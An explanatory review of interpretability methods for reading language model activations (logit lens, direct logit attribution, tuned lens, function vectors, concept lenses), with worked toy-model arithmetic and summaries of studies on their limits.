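# Reading language model activations through output tokens and sparse autoencoder features: limits and alternatives

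## What is there to read inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and predicts how it continues. It turns the text into numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and turns the result back into text. The numbers in between are its *activations*. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes, engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what models learn and why they behave as they do, therefore have to work out what a given activation stands for after the model is trained.

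Researchers mostly read activations in one of two ways. They convert an activation into words from the model's output vocabulary, or they split it into learned parts and try to label them. Both methods miss much of what an activation contains and sometimes give a wrong reading. Understanding why requires knowing where an activation comes from and how a model might store a concept in it.

### From text to numbers

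The correct continuation of the prompt "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" is "peso", although the word "currency" doesn't appear in the prompt. In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) built over 114,000 analogies from word pairs like these to find out which concepts a model's activations contain just before it answers.

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the *vocabulary*. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's open Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a token covers 3.94 characters of English text on average. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are often split into pieces. For example, when Bronzini and colleagues looked for the concept "peso" among their models' tokens, they counted the fragment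 "pes" as a match.

The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one list of numbers per token. In the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers. Such a list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The word "to" occurs twice in the prompt, and both occurrences start from the same vector because Llama 3, like most current models, takes word order into account only later, inside its layers (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). The vector for the final "to" therefore contains no information about Mexico at first. Whatever information leads to "peso" has to reach that position inside the layers.

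### A running sum

The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions. It has 32 *attention heads* that work in parallel, each using information from the vectors at the present and earlier positions to add something to the vector at the present position. The feed-forward block works on each position separately, and Barez and colleagues associate it with transforming information and retrieving facts. In the example, we would expect some heads to bring information about Mexico and about currencies to the final "to", and some feed-forward blocks to supply the link between them. Experiments are needed to identify which ones do so in a given model.

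Neither block replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it. If *h* is the vector at one position, *a* the output of attention and *f* the output of the feed-forward block, then layer ℓ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. They describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Written out from the first layer to the last, it is a plain sum, with *e* for the vector from the lookup table:

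$$h_{32} = e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{32} (a_\ell + f_\ell)$$

Each attention output is the sum of the outputs of its 32 heads, so the final vector at any position is the sum of 1,057 vectors: the starting vector, 1,024 from heads and 32 from feed-forward blocks. Because these vectors are added, a researcher can ask how much a single head contributed to the model's answer, and information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

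Counting the starting vector, the stream has 33 successive states at every position, or 135,168 numbers, so a ten-token prompt yields more than a million. But the stream has only 4,096 dimensions to carry the results of all the internal units, called neurons, in the model's feed-forward blocks. Each block has 14,336 neurons, which makes 458,752 across all layers.

### From numbers back to words

To predict the next token, the model uses only one of these vectors directly, the one at the last layer and the last position. It first normalises the vector, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard size. It then multiplies the result by the *unembedding matrix* W_U, which has one row of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. For the token *t* with row *w*, the model multiplies the row and the vector number by number and adds up the products:

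$$z_t = w_t \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_{32})$$

This score is the token's *logit*. It is a dot product, which is large and positive when two long arrows point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The unembedding matrix amounts to 128,000 arrows, and the model takes the dot product of the final vector with each one.

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

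$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, while a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. If the model predicts correctly, "peso", or the first piece of it, is the most probable token.

A language model's top prediction often doesn't show whether the model can do a task. Llama 4 Scout, the largest model that Bronzini and colleagues tested, ranked the target word first in only 8% of the analogies, which was worse than the much older GPT-2. It frequently predicted a space instead, though the right word was still often among its top five candidates. Someone who saw only the top prediction would conclude that the model could not do the task. This is one reason to look at vectors from earlier layers. The logit lens does this most directly, by applying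 the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to one of those vectors.

### Concepts as directions

There is little reason to expect any one of the 4,096 numbers to stand for Mexico. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, adjust the matrices that interact with it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before, even though every coordinate would have a different value. If a concept is represented in this space, it is more likely to correspond to a *direction*, a particular mixture of many coordinates, than to a single coordinate.

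That many concepts do correspond to directions is the linear representation hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with furriness: the further an activation extends along the furriness direction, the more strongly the model represents its input as involving fur. Different cats score high on furriness, on pointy ears and on much else, and so their activations lie close together. In symbols, an activation is roughly a weighted sum

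$$h \approx \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \alpha_3 v_3 + \dots$$

in which each *v* is the direction of one concept and each α says how strongly that concept is present. Some of the evidence is older than today's language models. In early systems that assigned one vector to each word, researchers could take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and land near "queen".

A 4,096-dimensional space has room for at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to each other. A model that can write about most subjects presumably needs to represent more concepts than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training very small networks to represent five properties of their input in only two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When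 each property was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues use the term *superposition* for storing more directions than the network has dimensions, which causes some interference between them. Suppose the directions are arrows of length one pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. If one property is present at strength 1 and the rest are absent, dot products give readings of 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two properties. The network's last step sets negative values to zero, but the positive ones remain and look like weak signs of absent properties. These errors seldom add up as long as few properties occur together. Larger spaces can also hold far more directions with little interference, because the number of directions that are almost at right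 angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a pattern that had long frustrated researchers. When a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, each neuron has to help represent many of them.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes how many concepts a model can store in this way from how many can be recovered. For *m* concepts, of which at most *k* are present at once, the number of dimensions need only grow as *k* log(*m*/*k*) if any decoding procedure is allowed. If each concept must be read with a single dot product, growth as *k*² log *m* is enough, and the paper proves that this cannot be improved much. In both cases the number of concepts can be exponential in the number of dimensions, so capacity is hardly the problem.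 But a concept can be present in an activation, stored along its own direction, even when no dot product recovers it accurately. The paper also shows that the best direction for detecting a concept need not be the one that stores it, because a detecting direction must be nearly orthogonal to the directions that store *other* concepts, and the concept's own storage direction may not be.

The linear picture has known exceptions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) proposes a version of superposition in which some concepts occupy several dimensions and do not break down into independent single directions. Barez and colleagues list other counterexamples and regard the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also caution that neurons that respond to unrelated things do not prove superposition, because such neurons can arise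 even in networks with enough neurons for every concept.

### Measuring a concept and changing it

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes using a direction that represents a concept both to measure how strongly the concept is present in an activation and to intervene on the model's behaviour with respect to that concept.

The standard tool for measurement is the *probe*, a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from activations. To build one for Mexico, the researcher collects activation vectors *h* from texts about Mexico and from other texts, then fits a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that *w* · *h* + *b* is high for the texts about Mexico and low for the others. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information about whether a text is about Mexico. But later layers may ignore that information, which could be a by-product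 of some other computation.

Interventions address this gap. *Ablation* removes a direction from an activation. For a direction *v* of length one, the researcher replaces *h* with

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

and lets the remaining layers run on the altered vector. *Steering* adds a direction instead, at a strength *c* that the researcher chooses:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

In the running example, one might ablate a supposed Mexico direction at the final "to". If this lowers the logit of "peso" more than ablating a random direction does, the model was relying on something along that direction. Steering towards Denmark at the same place should raise the logit of "krone". Such results are stronger evidence than a probe can give, but they can still be incomplete. Researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, and Barez and colleagues warn that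 this does not make it the only or the complete way the model represents refusal.

### Three questions for any reading

Whatever the method, there are three things to ask when someone offers a reading of an activation.

1. Can the method express what is there? Given the word "dog", according to Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, a model may extract such properties as "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A method that can only return single words has a chance with "animal" and "pet" but no direct way to return "has four legs".
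2. Is the name correct? A direction that responds to Mexico in ten examples may turn out to respond to Latin America, or to any country in the second half of an analogy.
3. Does the model use it? Here one needs ablation, steering or some other intervention, since a correct name for an idle piece of information explains nothing about the output.

The usual complaint about token readings, that the logit lens and its relatives return only tokens, falls under the first question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that even a newer lens, in its basic form, finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. The complaint about sparse autoencoders, small networks that split an activation into learned directions called features, falls under the second question, because the features come without names. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*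 (2026) says such tools "don't speak for themselves", so someone has to label the features afterwards, and the labels may be wrong.

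## How do direct logit attribution and the logit lens turn activations into words?

Direct logit attribution and the logit lens both reuse the unembedding matrix, which every language model has for turning vectors into words. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, after applying GPT-2's output step to vectors from its middle layers. The next year Elhage and colleagues wrote the logits of small models as a sum over separate paths through the network, which is the basis of direct logit attribution. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) projected single neurons onto the vocabulary. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for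 each layer.

### A logit as a sum

Let *c*₁ to *c*ₙ be the starting vector and the component outputs that add up to the final residual stream. If the model computed a token's logit only by taking the dot product of this sum with the token's unembedding vector *w*, the logit would equal *w*·*c*₁ + … + *w*·*c*ₙ, with one term for each vector.

The complication is the normalisation in between. In the Llama 3 models it divides the vector by its root mean square σ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant γ:

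$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sigma(h)}, \qquad \sigma(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j h_j^2}$$

Here *d* is the number of dimensions and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The constants γ are the same for every input, so a researcher can multiply them into the unembedding vectors once and forget about them. The scale σ is more awkward. It depends on the whole vector, so one large component changes the scale for all the others. The usual solution, which *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) spells out, is to record σ during the actual run and then treat it as a fixed number. The logit of token *t* becomes

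$$z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_t \cdot c_i}{\sigma}$$

and each term is the direct contribution of one component. Some models, GPT-2 among them, also subtract the vector's mean and add a constant when they normalise. The subtraction splits across components in the same way, and the constant becomes one more term.

Since nothing is left over, the contributions must add up to the logit the model computed, which gives a useful check on the code. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library that applies the same decomposition to reward models, which output a single score for an answer instead of predicting a token. The library replaces *w* with the vector that produces the score, and its tests check that the contributions and the constant add up to the model's score, to within the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

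The starting vector has not passed through any layer, so Elhage and colleagues note that its direct contribution can reflect only which tokens tend to follow the present one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from the present and earlier positions, so its contribution can be split by position. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this to measure how much each group of input tokens adds to a logit through a given head. For the prompt "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", this method would separately measure how much "Mexico" and "krone" each add to the logit for "peso" through a head.

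### An example small enough to check by hand

Take an invented model with three dimensions, four tokens and three components. All its γ are 1. The unembedding vectors are

- peso: (2, 1, 0)
- krone: (2, −1, 1)
- dollar: (2, 0, −1)
- Mexico: (−1, 2, 0)

At the last position of the prompt, the starting vector is (0, 0, 2). An attention head adds (1, 5, −1), and then a feed-forward block adds (6, 0, 0). The final vector is (7, 5, 1), and its scale σ is the square root of (49 + 25 + 1)/3, which is 5. The head's contribution to "peso" is therefore (2×1 + 1×5 + 0×(−1))/5 = 1.4. The other contributions follow in the same way:

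| Component | peso | krone | dollar | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Attention head | 1.4 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Feed-forward block | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | −1.2 |
| **Logit (sum)** | **3.8** | **2.0** | **2.6** | **0.6** |

Softmax turns these logits into 66% for "peso", 20% for "dollar", 11% for "krone" and 3% for "Mexico".

Judging by the first column alone, the feed-forward block is the main reason for the answer. But it raises all three currencies by the same amount, so it can't explain why the model prefers "peso" to "krone". For that we need the difference between the two logits, which splits just as a single logit does:

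$$z_A - z_B = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(w_A - w_B) \cdot c_i}{\sigma}$$

The token "peso" leads "krone" by 1.8. The head contributes 2.2 to this lead, the starting vector −0.4 and the feed-forward block nothing. "peso" leads "Mexico" by 3.2, of which the feed-forward block contributes 3.6 and the head −0.4. So we can only say which component produced "peso" if we specify the alternative token.

Differences are also useful for a more general reason, which is that a component that raises every logit equally has no effect on the prediction. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that this constant cancels in a difference. When a token has no obvious alternative to compare it with, the paper compares its logit with the average over the whole vocabulary. In the example, this reduces the feed-forward block's contribution to "peso" from 2.4 to 0.9 and the head's from 1.4 to 0.65. Rai and colleagues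 similarly recommend logit differences for intervention experiments, because a component that promotes both candidates cancels out.

A component's contribution is its share of the score in the run that took place, with σ fixed at its value in that run, so it doesn't predict what removing the component would do. Without the feed-forward block, the remaining vector would be (1, 5, 1), which has a scale of 3, and the logit of "peso" would be 2.33. Subtracting the block's contribution in the table gives 3.8 − 2.4 = 1.4 instead, because that calculation keeps the old σ. In a real model the gap can be much wider, because a component may act mainly through later components, in which case its direct contribution is a side effect, as *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) notes.

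### Stopping the model early

The logit lens leaves the components together and asks what the model would output if it stopped after layer ℓ:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Belrose and colleagues describe the final vector as *h*ₗ plus everything that later layers add, and the lens as setting those additions to zero. The scale σ is now that of the intermediate vector.

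In the example, the vector after the head and before the feed-forward block is (1, 5, 1), with a scale of 3. The lens gives "Mexico" a logit of 3 (62%) and "peso" 2.33 (32%), with "dollar" and "krone" far behind. After the feed-forward block, the lens reading is the model's output, with "peso" at 66%. A researcher who saw the top token change from "Mexico" to "peso" might conclude that the model first finds the country and then its currency. Real models sometimes show such sequences. When He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, gave Ministral-3-8B the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the top token was "city" at first and "Paris" in later layers.

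The two methods use nearly the same arithmetic. In the table, the starting vector and the head together contribute 1.4 to the score for "peso", and changing the divisor from 5 to 3 turns this into the logit lens's 2.33. Direct logit attribution splits the finished vector into parts and calculates how much each part contributes to the score of a token the researcher has chosen, while the logit lens takes a partial sum of the parts and ranks the whole vocabulary.

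Papers differ in how they use the two names. *Summing Up the Facts* calls direct logit attribution an extension of the logit lens, while Bronzini and colleagues use "Direct Logit Attribution" as another name for the logit lens. The best way to tell which method a paper means is to check whether it projects the output of a component or the state of the residual stream.

It isn't obvious that the logit lens should work, because the model normally applies its unembedding matrix only after the last layer. Nostalgebraist observed that one could build a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its vectors at every layer, and the lens would return nonsense on that model. Training is unlikely to produce such a model. Each layer adds to its input, so it can easily leave most of the vector unchanged, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over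 a few big ones.

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the readings typically went from nonsense to words of roughly the right kind, and then to good guesses well before the final layer. In the middle of the phrase "We train GPT-3, an autoregressive", after the fragment "aut", the lens at first gave "oreceptor" and only later "oregressive". But when the next word should have been a repeat of "plasma", a rare word from a few words earlier, "plasma" ranked first only in the very last layers. Nostalgebraist expected activations to contain information that no ranking of tokens would reveal, and chose the word "lens" for that reason.

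### A correction for each layer

The plain logit lens worked less well on several later models than on GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on GPT-Neo-2.7B. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half of the layers was often the most recent input token rather than a plausible next token.

They suggest two causes. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, which the final step has come to rely on and which the lens leaves out. The model may also represent the same information along different directions at different depths. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned vector *b* and a learned matrix *A* for each layer:

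$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts only *A* and *b* and leaves the model unchanged. It starts from a correction that does nothing and brings the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities for the same text. Training needs no labeled data because the model's own output is the target. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, *A* has about 17 million entries per layer, compared with 524 million for a new unembedding matrix with Llama 3's vocabulary.

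Suppose the invented model's feed-forward block adds (3, 0, 0) on an average text, and the tuned lens has learned only this, so *b* = (3, 0, 0) and *A* changes nothing. After the head, the corrected vector is (4, 5, 1). "Peso" scores 3.47 and "Mexico" 1.60, so the tuned lens gives the right answer one step before the plain lens. But part of the score for "Peso" comes from *b*, which is the same for every prompt. A tuned lens reading is a forecast of the model's output based on an activation, so it is not quite a list of what the activation contains.

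Belrose and colleagues tested models of up to 20 billion parameters and found that the tuned lens consistently predicted text much better than the plain lens. It was also less likely to favour certain tokens regardless of the input. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) found that a tuned lens revealed the computation behind a completion several layers earlier than the plain lens did. The newer Jacobian lens also transforms an activation before projecting it, but derives the transformation from the activation's average effect on the model's outputs.

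### Heads, neurons and other directions

The dot product works with any vector that has the right number of dimensions, not only a state of the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues give a single formula for residual states, head outputs, neurons and sparse autoencoder features. Projecting head outputs, for instance, helped researchers identify heads in GPT-2 that copy a person's name from earlier in a sentence into the prediction, and others that lower the correct name's logit.

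For neurons, the projection separates what is fixed from what depends on the input. A feed-forward block's output is a sum over its neurons, and each neuron *i* adds a fixed vector *v*ᵢ multiplied by its current activity *m*ᵢ. Its effect on token *t*, leaving normalisation aside, is

$$m_i\,(w_t \cdot v_i)$$

The part in brackets is the same for every input, so a researcher can rank the vocabulary for a neuron without running the model on any text. One GPT-2 neuron that Geva and colleagues examined has "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi" among its top tokens.

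To find out how typical this is, Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of 120 randomly chosen neurons. A pattern counted if at least four tokens shared it. In GPT-2, 37% of the tokens belonged to some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. For the outputs of whole feed-forward blocks, the figure was 12% after excluding patterns of punctuation and common function words. So splitting a vector into parts makes token readings more meaningful, though most of the top tokens still fitted no pattern the students could see. The students may have missed some, since they saw lists of word fragments with no context. The researchers also tested the readings by strengthening ten neurons in GPT-2, which cut the toxicity of its text by almost half.

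Researchers can also project a direction that doesn't belong to any component. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning that models write before answering. The models often gave the right final answer without correcting the error in their written reasoning. The researchers subtracted the average activation in undisturbed runs from the average in these recoveries, and projected the difference onto the vocabulary. For Qwen3-4B the top two tokens were "wrongly" and "Nope", and for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 the list began with "Wait". The Qwen list also contains "really" and "that", so interpreting the direction as error detection depends on selecting the words that fit. Steering supports this interpretation better, because adding the direction made the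 models better at spotting mistakes and subtracting it made them worse.

A person reading such a list has to work out what its tokens have in common. In the invented model, the feed-forward block's output (6, 0, 0), projected alone, gives "peso", "krone" and "dollar" the same score. The obvious summary is "currency", but that word isn't one of the model's four tokens.

### Where the methods work best

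The plain methods need no training or labelled examples, and they take little compute. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one logit lens reading takes about 524 million multiplications, roughly a fifteenth of the work of running the model on a single token. Reading all 32 layers at a position takes about twice as much work as computing those layers.

Both methods work best near the output, where the vectors are close to the form that the unembedding matrix was trained to decode. He et al. applied the plain logit lens to Qwen3.5-2B, a 24-layer model, as it read "It was the best of times, it was". After the first word, the lens gave "Magdalena" for five layers in a row and later "chy" for six. After "best of", it gave "times" from layer 19 onwards. At the last layer, its top token was the correct next token at five of the eight positions.

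Direct logit attribution avoids this problem because it always works with the final vector. It also gives a contribution for every head from a single run of the model. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used direct logit attribution to deal with conflicting instructions. For example, a developer's system prompt might tell a model to answer in English while the user asks for French. Models are supposed to follow the developer but often don't.

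Their method runs the model once on the prompt and finds the token it is about to output. For each head, it separately adds up the direct contributions of the developer's words and the user's words to that token's logit. In heads where the user's words contribute more, it strengthens the vectors that the head takes from the developer's words and weakens those from the user's. An earlier steering method chose which heads to adjust by testing candidates one at a time, which takes a lot of computation.

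On one set of conflicting instructions, Llama-3.1-70B followed the developer 4.9% of the time before the adjustment and 92.0% after it. On another set, the 8-billion-parameter version went from 6.8% to 83.5%. The attribution covers only the first token of the answer, but that is often the token that matters in cases like these, where the first word determines whether the answer is in English or French.

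## What can a list of output tokens not express?

The logit lens scores every token in a model's vocabulary, and together these scores preserve almost everything in the activation. Most of the loss occurs when a researcher keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, usually five or ten from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, and treats each one as a concept. The vocabulary itself is a smaller limit, though a model with no token for "currency" can never put "currency" on the list.

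### What the full set of logits preserves

Let *x* be an activation after normalisation, with *d* numbers, and let *z* be the logits of all *V* tokens. Then *z* = W_U *x*, which amounts to *V* equations in *d* unknowns. There are far more equations than unknowns. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) lists 201,088 tokens and 2,880 dimensions for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions for Google's Gemma-2-2B. As long as every direction in the activation space affects at least some logits, the equations have exactly one solution:

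$$x = (W_U^\top W_U)^{-1} W_U^\top z$$

A linear probe on the logits can find anything that a linear probe on *x* can find. The main information missing from the logits is the length of the original activation, which normalisation removes.

The condition holds almost exactly in practice. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) examined ten models of up to 8 billion parameters and found directions with almost no effect on the logits only in the two Qwen models, three out of 2,048 in the smaller and two out of 4,096 in the larger.

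The invented model from the previous section, with its three dimensions and four tokens, shows where the loss comes in. Its final activation after normalisation was (1.4, 1.0, 0.2). Suppose that the third coordinate records whether the prompt is an analogy (positive) or a plain list of words (negative), and compare two activations that differ only in its sign:

| Activation | peso | dollar | krone | Mexico |
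|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 1.0, 0.2), analogy | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| (1.4, 1.0, −0.2), plain list | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Both activations rank the four tokens in the same order, so even a complete ranking of the vocabulary can't distinguish them, but the logits can. The first coordinate is (2 × logit of "peso" − logit of "Mexico") / 5, which is 1.4 for both activations. The third coordinate is twice the first coordinate minus the logit of "dollar", which is 0.2 for the first activation and −0.2 for the second.

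Someone who saw the logits but didn't know this formula would notice only that "krone" had gone up a little and "dollar" had gone down, which doesn't suggest an analogy. To find the right combination of logits, a researcher would need examples of analogies and of plain lists, and would in effect be training a probe.

The vocabulary bound is therefore a limit on short lists. A list of the top ten tokens identifies the ten unembedding vectors that have the largest dot products with the activation. With Llama 3's vocabulary, such a list can carry at most about 170 bits, while an activation of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. Information whose direction is unlike that of any token can affect the list only by shifting the scores of tokens that mean something else. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for people outside the field, warns that information the model relies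 on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

### Names, phrases and pieces of words

"Black hole" is two tokens, and the unembedding matrix has no row for the pair. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence to complete with the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to identify the object as a black hole first. At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth among the tokens, but that token alone doesn't distinguish a black hole from black coffee. The logit lens has the same problem because it ranks the same vocabulary. Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't help much either, because "hole black" has the same sum.

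The idea that models work with units longer than a token dates back to at least 2024, when Feucht and colleagues used the term "implicit vocabulary items" in a paper's title.

Gong and colleagues tested how well the pieces of a word can represent the whole word. They took 500 words that have their own token, such as "airport", and forced five models to read each one as two tokens, "air" and "port". The whole word's own direction under the lens served as the correct answer. The first piece's direction was closest to the right word in only 29% to 58% of cases, depending on the model, and the average of the two pieces did little better.

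They then put the two pieces into a prompt asking the model to remember a concept, and averaged the model's activations over the neutral sentence that followed. The resulting direction matched the right word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases. So the models combine the pieces into something close to the whole word, but the combination isn't a sum of token directions.

The same procedure can produce a direction for "black hole", which has no single token to compare with. Gong and colleagues used this to build a method called Concept Lens. It takes high-ranking tokens as possible first tokens, has the model complete them into phrases, and scores each phrase by how well its direction agrees with the activation. They tested it on 2,400 prompts that each describe a concept of two to four tokens without naming it. When they included the right phrase among the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80%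 to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the underlying lens. When the method had to find the phrase itself, the figure was lower, at 23% to 62%, mostly because the right phrase never became a candidate.

They also tested whether the models use these directions by removing the direction of the concept a prompt required and adding that of another concept. The other concept's answer then appeared among the top ten tokens in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions. This is good evidence that many of the activations contained a multi-token concept that affected the answer, although the token list showed at most the concept's first token.

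Some of the phrases describe things that would be hard to express in a single word. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent and a contradictory version of a puzzle. Concept Lens ranked "youngest person" highly for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory one. This is one selected example, but someone checking a model's reasoning would want to see this kind of difference.

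When a token in the list is only a word fragment, the reader has to guess which word it belongs to. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, looks for pieces of romanised words in logit lens readings. It uses only the last ten layers, where the pieces were legible in the examples, and treats the pieces as a sign of what can be decoded rather than as evidence of what the model uses.

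Whole words can be ambiguous too, because a token has one unembedding vector for all its meanings. If "pound" is listed with "ounce" and "kilogram", it probably means the weight, but if the other tokens are unrelated fragments, it could just as well mean the currency.

### Tasks that no word stands for

To complete "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model has to infer that it should give opposites. English has words for this task, such as "antonym", but the model may not represent the task along the directions of those words.

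Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied such representations with *function vectors*, directions that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. To make one for antonyms, Nadaf averaged the activations at the last position over 15 prompts with correct worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples:

$$v_{\text{task}} = \mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{with examples}}) - \mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{without examples}})$$

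Adding this vector to a prompt without examples should make the model give the antonym. The study covers 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, plurals, Spanish translations, the colours of objects and the first letters of words. Nadaf worded each task in eight ways and used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf compared two scores. The steering score is how often the model gave the right answer after the vector was added, at the best layer and strength. The lens score is how often the first token of the right answer was in the logit lens's top ten at the best layer, without steering. For the one task that reverses the sentiment of a text, the lens score instead measures whether the activation leans towards positive or negative words. Nadaf counted anything above 10% as a success, and expected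 to find tasks that the lens could decode but the vector could not induce. The opposite was more common:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Lens finds the answer** | 58 | 3 |
| **Lens does not find it** | 10 | 1 |

In the base version of Llama, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens scored no higher than 5.6% at any layer. For first letters in the instruction-tuned version, steering scored 96% and the lens 4.7%. The detailed results contain exceptions to this gap, although Nadaf calls it universal. For Spanish translations in the base version of Mistral, the lens scored 100% and steering 92%.

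The ten cases are weaker evidence against the lens than they seem, for two reasons. First, the lens scores come from prompts without steering, and at the last layer a lens reading is the model's own prediction. A best score of 5.6% therefore means that the model seldom had the right capital among its ten most likely next tokens. It may not have computed the capital at all until the vector was added. Second, the scoring rules differ. For most tasks, steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens succeeds only if it lists the answer's first token as a likely next token. If the model starts its answer with a space or a line break, steering could succeed where the lens fails.

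Nadaf also read the activations after adding the vector. In instruction-tuned Mistral, the lens score for the colours of objects rose from 1.2% to 91.8%, so the vector did lead to a readable answer there. In the base version of Llama, the score for capitals stayed below 8% even though steering worked, but the rule about the first token also applies here.

Projecting the function vectors onto the vocabulary gives more direct evidence. The vectors for past tenses, plurals and Spanish translations steered the model with over 90% accuracy, yet their top 50 tokens included "deo", "aber", "aday" and "oman". Depending on the model, 0.3% to 3.5% of the top tokens, averaged over tasks, were correct answers to any item in the task. The vector for first letters was a partial exception. In the base version of Llama, about 82% of the vector's top tokens were single characters, so the list showed the form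 of the answer but not which letter was right.

Nadaf concludes that a function vector contains an instruction rather than an answer. In support of this, steering often worked best in the first quarter of the network, while answers became readable much later, with a median gap of 12 layers. The layers in between turn the instruction into an answer.

Nadaf tested whether early layers simply use different coordinates from the unembedding matrix by training a form of tuned lens to bring each layer's activations close to those of the last layer. There were 14 unreadable but steerable cases in this part of the study, instead of 10, and the lens made only one of them readable. That case was first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, where the score rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. The function vectors still projected to nonsense. However, this lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate, while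 the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues can also mix coordinates. Nadaf describes the restriction as conservative, but it means that the lens's failure rules out less than the failure of a stronger decoder would.

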